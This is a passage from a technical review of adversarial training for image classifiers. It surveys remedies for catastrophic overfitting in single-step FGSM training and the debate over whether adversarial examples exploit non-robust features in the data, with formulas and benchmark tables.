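The step changed continually on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet at 8/255. AAER is Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal examples.

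| Method | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

These results use fixed settings, but Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for several of the other methods and found none that did well on PathMNIST without a large loss on other datasets. Strong noise therefore doesn't work on every dataset.

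Teymourian and colleagues also removed parts of SORA one at a time on PathMNIST. The full method reached 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy was 45.35% without the random choice of step for each colour value, but fell to 17.23% without the curvature-based step. They stress variety in their account of epsilon overfitting, but on this dataset stopping the attack near the peak of the loss mattered much more. This favours the idea that training collapses when the attack no longer finds harmful perturbations. Variety may be enough to prevent that on CIFAR-10, where the loss is easier to keep locally linear.

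### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the shape of the budget instead. An ℓp limit requires (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε. With p = 2 this limits the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the usual limit on each colour value. The best one-step attack on a linear loss is

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

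When p is infinite, q is 1 and this is FGSM. When p is 2, the perturbation points along the gradient, so input values with small gradients barely change.

They started from the observation that FGSM training collapsed at 8/255 while training with a Euclidean budget of 32/255 did not. But the two budgets differ greatly in size. The Euclidean budget allows a perturbation of length 0.13, while a full FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. De Jorge and colleagues found that one-step training also collapses under Euclidean limits once the budget is large enough, so the shape of the budget can't be the whole explanation.

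Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse occurs when a few colour values hold most of the gradient and the attack still moves all of them by the full budget. They measure the concentration with a participation ratio, adapted from quantum mechanics:

$$\text{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

PR₁ equals d if all d components of the gradient have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation is √(PR₁/d). Suppose that 307 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values have gradients of equal size and the rest have gradients close to zero. The cosine is then 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees. FGSM changes the other 2,765 values by just as much as the 307. Those changes add almost nothing to the predicted rise in loss but make up nine tenths of the perturbation's squared length, which makes the prediction inaccurate.

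In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio fell sharply as the collapse began. This fits the proposal but doesn't show that concentration comes first, because the gradients also change direction and grow larger at that point.

A fixed p didn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, values of 32 and above still led to collapse, while very low values such as 2 and 4 were stable but left the network much less robust. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training already failed at 16. The adaptive method therefore chooses p separately for each image. It uses the approximation

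$$\cos\theta_p\approx\sqrt{\frac{\text{PR}_1}{d}}\,\big(1+(q-1)\,\Delta H\big),$$

where θₚ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. ΔH, the entropy gap, is another measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. If ρᵢ is component i's share of ‖g‖₁, ΔH is the plain average of −log ρᵢ minus the average weighted by those shares. The method picks q so that the angle shrinks by a chosen fraction, usually between 1% and 10%.

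Adaptive training didn't collapse in the reported tests, including runs of 200 epochs, and in one comparison it took only 2% longer than FGSM. On ImageNet at 6/255 it reached 19.79% robust accuracy, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. The chosen fraction still differed between datasets, at 1% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100 in the main comparison.

Lowering p also shortens the perturbation, so these results don't separate concentration from length. For a CIFAR-10 gradient whose components follow a bell curve, reducing the angle by 2% gives a p of about 73. The perturbation is then about 0.89 times as long as in plain FGSM, the same as in FGSM-RS. But the adaptive method shortens it most when the gradient is concentrated, by making smaller changes to input values with small gradients. It may therefore remove the part of the perturbation that contributes error while weakening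 the attack only slightly.

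## Penalties that keep the loss locally linear

Noise and shorter steps change the attack, which affects the shape of the loss only indirectly. Other remedies keep the same attack and add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the loss becomes less linear around an image. If FGSM training collapses because the loss stops being locally linear, such a penalty should prevent the collapse.

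### Penalties without adversarial training

Researchers first proposed these penalties as a replacement for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, but the reduction could have been a side effect. To test this, they reduced the curvature directly, without training on any attacked images.

Making every eigenvalue of the Hessian H small means penalising the sum of their squares, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Each direction costs a backward pass, so averaging over many would be slow. But only a few directions have high curvature, and the gradient tends to point towards them. Their method, CURE, therefore uses only the FGSM direction:

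$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2,\qquad z=\frac{\text{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\lVert\text{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\rVert}.$$

Here h is the length of the step and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Fine-tuning an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with this objective for 20 epochs raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%. Its accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement. The curvature averaged over all directions also fell, although the penalty applies to only one direction.

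This is good evidence that a flatter loss makes a network more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. Halving every gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the loss any straighter relative to its slope, so some of the gain could come from smaller gradients.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise steepness and bending separately. They start from the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget:

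$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\right| .$$

No perturbation within the budget can then change the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(x), so an attack can only succeed if the loss is steep or bends. Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, penalises both terms at the perturbation δ* where the linear prediction is worst:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(x)+\mu\left|\delta^{*}\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\right| .$$

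Finding δ* takes several gradient steps, much like a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide network trained this way kept 51.13% accuracy under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, compared with 48.79% for PGD training. Its accuracy fell 3 points between the weakest and strongest attacks in the comparison, while the PGD-trained network's fell 8. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% accuracy at 4/255 and trained five times as fast as standard adversarial training.

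Qin and colleagues also measured γ in networks trained with different numbers of PGD steps. It was around 10 after training with one or two steps, but around 0.1 after four or more. A network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the FGSM attack and added a penalty to keep it accurate. GradAlign penalises low gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby:

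$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})+\lambda\left(1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\right).$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the image and use its signs to make the FGSM perturbation.
2. Draw a random η within the budget and compute the gradient at x + η.
3. Add the penalty to the loss at the attacked image.
4. Update the weights to reduce the total.

The last part is slow to compute. The penalty contains derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, so the update depends on how those derivatives change with each weight. The software has to record the backward pass and then backpropagate through it, which is called double backpropagation and made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. CURE and LLR need it too. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of larger images in 200 classes, Pan and Yao measured 35,944 seconds for GradAlign and 28,575 for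 PGD training, the multi-step method that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping. PGD-2 refers to training with two gradient steps.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + penalty on gradient length | 46.69% | 13.64% |
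| FGSM + CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

All the methods compared did about equally well at perturbation sizes up to 6/255. GradAlign still prevented a collapse at 24/255 and 32/255, although at 32/255 the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's robust accuracy to 44.54% at 8/255, a drop similar to that of other networks that had not collapsed, and to 20.56% at 16/255.

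The penalty helps only where training would otherwise collapse. At 8/255, PGD-2 doesn't collapse, and GradAlign slightly lowered its accuracy. At 16/255, PGD-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs, which suggests that training with two gradient steps sometimes collapses, as training with one step can. GradAlign reduced the standard deviation to 0.4 points.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign without the FGSM attack, the network gained hardly any robustness. GradAlign's cosine ignores the gradient's length, so a steep linear loss incurs no penalty. This makes GradAlign a cleaner test than CURE. Since it provides little robustness by itself, its benefit in FGSM training most likely comes from keeping the attack accurate.

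They also tried comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at the FGSM point instead of at a random point. This made little difference, so in these experiments, using random points apparently didn't leave out much of the loss's curvature along the attack path.

### ELLE, a cheaper test of linearity

A straight line can be recognised without computing its slope: the value at any point between two others is their weighted average. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, turned this into a penalty called ELLE. They draw two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a random α between 0 and 1, and compute

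$$E=\Big|\ell\big((1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\Big|^2 .$$

The formula uses only three values of the loss, so it does not require double backpropagation. For a smooth loss, the slope cancels inside the bars, leaving approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the curvature along the line from xₐ to x_b.

In the earlier example with one colour value, a slope of 1 and a bend of 64, if the two ends are the original image and the FGSM point and α is ½, the loss at the midpoint is 0.0079 above the average of the losses at the two ends. The square of this difference is about 0.00006. λ has to be in the thousands because the squared differences are so small. With λ = 5,000, the penalty is 0.31.

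Training on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE's three extra forward passes also increase memory use. A variant, ELLE-A, switches the penalty on only when it seems necessary. It starts with λ at zero and raises it to its maximum whenever E is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. Otherwise, it shrinks λ a little at every step.

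At 8/255, FGSM with ELLE reached 42.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.32% for ELLE-A, 44.66% for GradAlign and 46.95% for PGD-10. At 16/255, ELLE reached 18.28%, GradAlign 17.46% and PGD-10 24.77%. ELLE roughly matches GradAlign in much less time, but multi-step training with PGD-10 is still much more accurate at 16/255.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that GradAlign could itself collapse. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 13.67% at 8/255 with a standard deviation of 9.69, which is consistent with two successful runs and one near zero, and it scored 0.00% at 10/255. On CIFAR-10 it collapsed at 8/255 under one 200-epoch schedule. Strengthening the penalty doesn't easily fix this, since at 26/255 only one of the seven values of λ they tried avoided both a collapse and a network that gives every image the same label.

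That second failure shows a flaw in the cosine measure. A constant loss is perfectly linear, but its gradients are almost zero and point in arbitrary directions. In these runs the misalignment rose to 1, its value for perpendicular gradients, while ELLE's error correctly went to zero.

ELLE is similarly sensitive to λ. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed when λ was 100 or 1,000, and was stable but less robust at small budgets when λ was 100,000. With the recommended values, Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw no collapse in any of their settings, including runs of 1,000 epochs.

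### One protocol for more than twenty methods

Researchers' comparisons usually favour their own method, if only because they tune it most carefully. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark reimplements all methods in one codebase and trains each for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and data. It uses an 18-layer ResNet for both CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao don't state the perturbation budget, but the CIFAR-10 scores are typical of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

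| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
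| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training. LIET removes information about the label during training.

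N-FGSM and GradAlign were almost equally robust on CIFAR-10, but N-FGSM trained in about a third of the time. N-FGSM was also more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. Explicitly enforcing linearity therefore had little or no advantage over adding noise in these tests. The newer FGSM-PGI and LIET did better than both on all three datasets, and LIET slightly exceeded the best PGD result on Tiny-ImageNet.

The last row is the fair multi-step reference. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights, to every method. But they list PGD with and without it, and the two rows differ by six points on CIFAR-10, so the plain PGD row probably lacks it. Comparing a single-step method with that row would make the method look better than it is.

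The benchmark scores can also hide a collapse, because Pan and Yao kept the version of the network from each run with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. Plain FGSM's score of 37.28%, with a clean accuracy of 69.17%, is much closer to the results of Wong and colleagues' early-stopped network than to those of a collapsed one. The scores measure how robust a method gets at its best, and a low standard deviation doesn't show that training stayed stable to the end.

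This selection missed the probable collapse of one ELLE run on CIFAR-10, described earlier, because the collapse was barely visible under PGD-10. The standard deviation was 3.46 points under PGD-10, compared with 25.27 under AutoAttack.

This result contradicts the original claim that ELLE avoids catastrophic overfitting, at least as a general claim. The cause may be an unsuitable λ or a detail of the new implementation, since ELLE was much more stable on the other two datasets. But a penalty that works only at the right strength reduces the risk of collapse without eliminating it. Similarly, NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

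### Is local linearity necessary?

Local linearity is sufficient to prevent a collapse if FGSM training never collapses while the loss stays nearly linear, and necessary if training always collapses once the loss stops being nearly linear. The penalties are evidence that it is sufficient. GradAlign's collapses don't clearly contradict this, because a penalty that is too weak may fail to keep the loss nearly linear.

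Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, tested the second claim by training a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at 16/255. They measured accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 test images. With GradAlign, linearity stayed high and robustness never declined. Without any penalty, robustness kept rising after linearity had fallen considerably. It then dropped and recovered between about epochs 20 and 60, even though linearity was close to zero by then. Sivashankar and Selvam compare this fall and recovery to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again. They conclude that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent a collapse but isn't necessary.

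They also tried a penalty that pushes the weight matrices of the fully connected layers towards orthogonality, so that each layer roughly preserves the lengths of its inputs. Orthogonality and linearity rose and fell together, but the penalty didn't stop linearity from falling. GradAlign made the weights more orthogonal without this penalty. Orthogonal weights therefore look more like a by-product of a linear loss than a way to obtain one.

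The recovery is weak evidence, because PGD-10 was the only attack used. PGD is least reliable when gradients at neighbouring points are almost perpendicular, and the recovered network may have seemed robust only because its gradients were masked. Testing it with AutoAttack would help to show whether this was the case. The network was also much smaller than those in most other studies, and Sivashankar and Selvam note that its robustness and linearity didn't fall at the same time, whereas in a larger ResNet they do.

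Their conclusion is still plausible. Durgule's more robust network had a cosine of only 0.198 between successive gradients, so robustness in general doesn't require a nearly linear loss. Single-step training also needs FGSM to find a harmful perturbation, but FGSM can do that even if the gradient changes a lot, for instance where the loss curves upward along the attack direction. Low gradient alignment is a sign that the attack may fail, but it is the failure that removes the pressure to stay robust.

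### Where the collapse occurs

The budget at which plain FGSM training collapses depends on the images and the network. In the table, the VGG-16 result comes from de Jorge and colleagues and the ImageNet collapse from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. The other results come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

| Data | Network | No collapse at | Collapse at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
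| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 8/255 |

Adversarial training can collapse on ImageNet too at larger budgets, although in 2020 the dataset looked like an exception. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255, the budgets that earlier work had used, and robust accuracy held at 42.1% and 30.6%. GradAlign changed little because there was no catastrophic overfitting to prevent. At 8/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured robust accuracy of only 5.23% for FGSM, 13.32% for N-FGSM and 14.58% for N-FGSM with ELLE-A.

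Results at a perturbation budget of 6/255 conflict. In 2020 experiments, plain FGSM reached 20.6% robust accuracy, while FGSM from a random start collapsed to 0.1% after about three epochs, the reverse of the usual pattern. Mehouachi and Jabari later measured 0.08% for plain FGSM at the same budget. The 2020 figures come from single runs, and near the threshold a small difference in training may determine whether the model collapses.

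Results on ImageNet also show that perturbation length doesn't give a general threshold for collapse. A full FGSM perturbation at 4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, which is 3.5 times the length at which FGSM training collapses on CIFAR-10.

With longer training, the collapse occurs at smaller budgets. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with N-FGSM for 200 epochs, robustness collapsed at 18/255 and above on CIFAR-10 and at 8/255 and above on SVHN. In 1,000-epoch runs, the networks lost and regained robustness within a few epochs. Results also depend on the network. After 30 epochs of N-FGSM at 26/255, an 18-layer network had 10.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a wider one had only 3.31%. ELLE-A raised the wider network's accuracy to 12.22%. All of these networks are convolutional.

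### Attacks that change only a few pixels

A sparse attack can change only a limited number of pixels, but it can set each of them to any value. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 against these attacks. When the attacker could change 20 pixels, training with a 20-step attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy, while training with a one-step attack gave 0.0%.

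Zhong and colleagues repeated the test that had revealed harmful points along the FGSM path, scaling down the one-step perturbation. The collapsed network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images with the full perturbation. Its accuracy was lowest at a fifth of the full perturbation, but was still 69.1%. A strong sparse attack reduced accuracy to zero, and it changed very different pixels from those the one-step attack had chosen. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack fails because it picks the wrong pixels, rather than because it changes them by the wrong amount.

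GradAlign and random starts help under the usual budget, but they didn't solve this problem. One likely reason is that a sparse attack can turn a black pixel white, and the gradient at the original image doesn't reliably predict how such a large change affects the loss. GradAlign only makes gradients agree within a small distance of the image.

Accuracy on clean images also fluctuated sharply throughout training instead of falling once. Zhong and colleagues connect this to how the adversarial loss depends on the weights. A small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, which makes the gradient for the weight update jump. They prove an upper bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations, which can be much larger for sparse attacks than under the usual limits. Their remedy uses soft labels, which spread some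 probability over the wrong classes, and a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. Both smooth the loss with respect to the weights, while CURE, LLR, GradAlign and ELLE smooth it with respect to the image.

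## Features that predict the label but do not survive perturbation

The remedies described so far change the attack or the shape of the loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) instead traces much of the vulnerability to the images themselves. It argues that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well, that ordinary training relies on these patterns, and that a small perturbation can reverse them. An adversarial example would then contain real evidence for the wrong class, though people can't see it.

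### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho\qquad\text{for some }\rho>0 .$$

The feature is robust if some correlation is left after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

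$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma\qquad\text{for some }\gamma>0 ,$$

where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. If the second average is negative, an attacker can make a useful feature point, on balance, to the wrong class. This is a useful, non-robust feature.

For a linear feature, a weighted sum a·x divided by its standard deviation σ, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the second average exactly. With a limit of ε on each colour value, it is

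$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_1}{\sigma},$$

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose a perturbation can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, and two features predict an image's label. The first is a single colour value that is 0.25 above or below its average, on the side that matches the label in 90% of images. The second is the average of 1,000 colour values. Each of these is shifted by 0.01 towards the correct side, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, so any one of them alone predicts the label only 54% of the time.

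| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong value | 90% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Average of 1,000 weak values | 99.9% | 0.95 | −2.04 | 0% |

The attack can shift every weak value by about three times the 0.01 that carries the information, and their average then predicts the wrong class almost every time. The attack can't change the sign of the strong value.

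### Why ordinary training uses them

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images, where the average of the weak values is the better predictor. The objective does not penalize that average for being fragile.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on data of this kind no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Their inputs have one strong value, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak ones with an average shift of η. With a budget of 2η, an attacker can make the weak values look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that is wrong on a share r of clean inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most

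$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,r .$$

If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. To be right 99% of the time, it must follow the weak values on at least four fifths of the inputs where the strong value points to the wrong label. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look like these, so the classifier gets at least four fifths of them wrong. More data doesn't raise this limit. A classifier that uses only the strong value scores 95% with or without an attack, and adversarial training of a linear classifier produces it.

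Similarly, on handwritten digits, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels below some level of correlation. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier from ordinary training by using only the well-correlated pixels.

The theorem shows that some data distributions force this trade-off, but not that real images do. With small training sets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on digits. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still picks up the non-robust feature.

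### Training on images without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to choose which ones to keep. They trained this network, a 50-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with PGD. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of x. They gave the resulting image x's label. The features that the robust network uses should still predict this label, but the other features should not, because they come from a randomly chosen image.

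They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they used the same procedure to build a second set of images from an ordinary network. The budgets in the table are Euclidean lengths, and they are small compared with a full FGSM perturbation at 8/255, which has length 1.74.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
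| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| PGD, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20%. The result was similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, so the images probably don't just encode the first network's weights.

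But the robustness fades quickly as the allowed perturbation grows. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each colour value. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where PGD training gave 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues then built images from the new network's hidden layer, and these looked much more like images built from an ordinary network than like those built from a robust one. They conclude that the network had gone back to non-robust features, which it could still extract from the supposedly robust images. A feature depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image, so filtering the data can't fully control which features a network learns.

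### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image and ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, so the image looked unchanged. They then labelled each image with its new class and trained a fresh network on the relabelled images. For example, a picture that a person would recognise as a cat might be labelled "deer", with only the perturbation linking it to that label.

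They tested the new network on unmodified images with their true labels:

| New label | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset (9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second version is the harder test because every cat is labelled "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would call them all deer and get almost nothing right. The trained network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the new network had learned the visible content. Training therefore favoured the faint patterns when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, even though the visible patterns predicted the training labels perfectly.

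In label leaking, described earlier, a network also gets the label from a perturbation, but the pattern there may be an artefact of the attack. The test images in this experiment are unperturbed, so the patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. This makes Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that the boundary tilts to fit accidents of the training data hard to accept as a full explanation.

The result also suggests a third explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, besides a shared linear component and a direction fixed by the training data. Networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one network reverses them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images. The architectures that scored higher on the true test set were also fooled more often by the original network's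 adversarial examples.

### The objections of 2019

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of six comments on the paper published in the online journal Distill, points out that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. If the new labels are random, a model can learn from even this slight change. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove robust. With random labels, it reached 23.5% on the true test set, well above the 10% expected by chance, but with the next-class labels it reached only 6.81%. Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels but probably not the 43.7% with next-class labels, so the next-class version is the more reliable evidence.

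Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network can't be copying weights, because the effect also occurs when the two networks have different architectures. They argued that if it is copying features, this is what they had hypothesized, because a network that had copied useless features would do badly on real photographs.

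Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no non-robust features. His attack pushes an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping it in the correct class for ten others. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. Only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with these perturbations, accuracy on the true test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

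He also found a case in which the data has no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand perturbations of 0.9 on this task. An 18-layer ResNet was robust after one epoch, but overfitting made it vulnerable. Once it had been trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, it failed at 0.01 on almost every test image.

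Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They claim that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because PGD also finds examples based on useful features. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the paper's title.

The definition can count a feature as useful and non-robust even when everything predictive in it is robust, as Goh showed in his other comment. Adding 1,000 values of pure noise, each with a weight of 0.01, to the strong colour value from the earlier example gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.79, which falls to −0.58 under attack. The next-class experiment rules out mixtures like this as the explanation. With such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the noise, and the new network would learn to link the strong value to the wrong class. But no definition yet separates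 these mixtures from features whose predictive part is itself non-robust.

### How general are these features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help when a network trains without labels. They trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest ratio across all methods was 0.791 for CIFAR-10 images containing only robust features and 0.307 for images containing only non-robust features. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods.

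Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This narrows the original claim but does not refute it, because the definition requires only a correlation with the label. A pattern can help identify a class without helping to fill in a missing patch. All the adversarial training discussed here uses labels, so the relevant test is whether a feature helps predict them.

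Non-robust features can also be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many adversarial examples use features and how many are bugs like Nakkiran's. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random initial weights and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. If the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes, the example probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful PGD examples fell below this threshold at a perturbation size of 3/255, but 0.2% did at 8/255. In an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%.

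The loss around the bugs had unusually sharp dips. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. The features remained as fragile as before, since changing them took an average perturbation of about 3/255 with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with 13/255 in an adversarially trained network. Bugs and fragile features therefore seem to be at least partly separate weaknesses. However, the method for distinguishing them counts anything that transfers between copies of the network as a feature, which assumes that all the copies learn the same features.

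### Interference between features that share directions

A more recent proposal moves the cause from the images into the network's internal representation. A layer with m units has room for only m perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features than that if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and activity aᵢ, reading feature j from the layer gives

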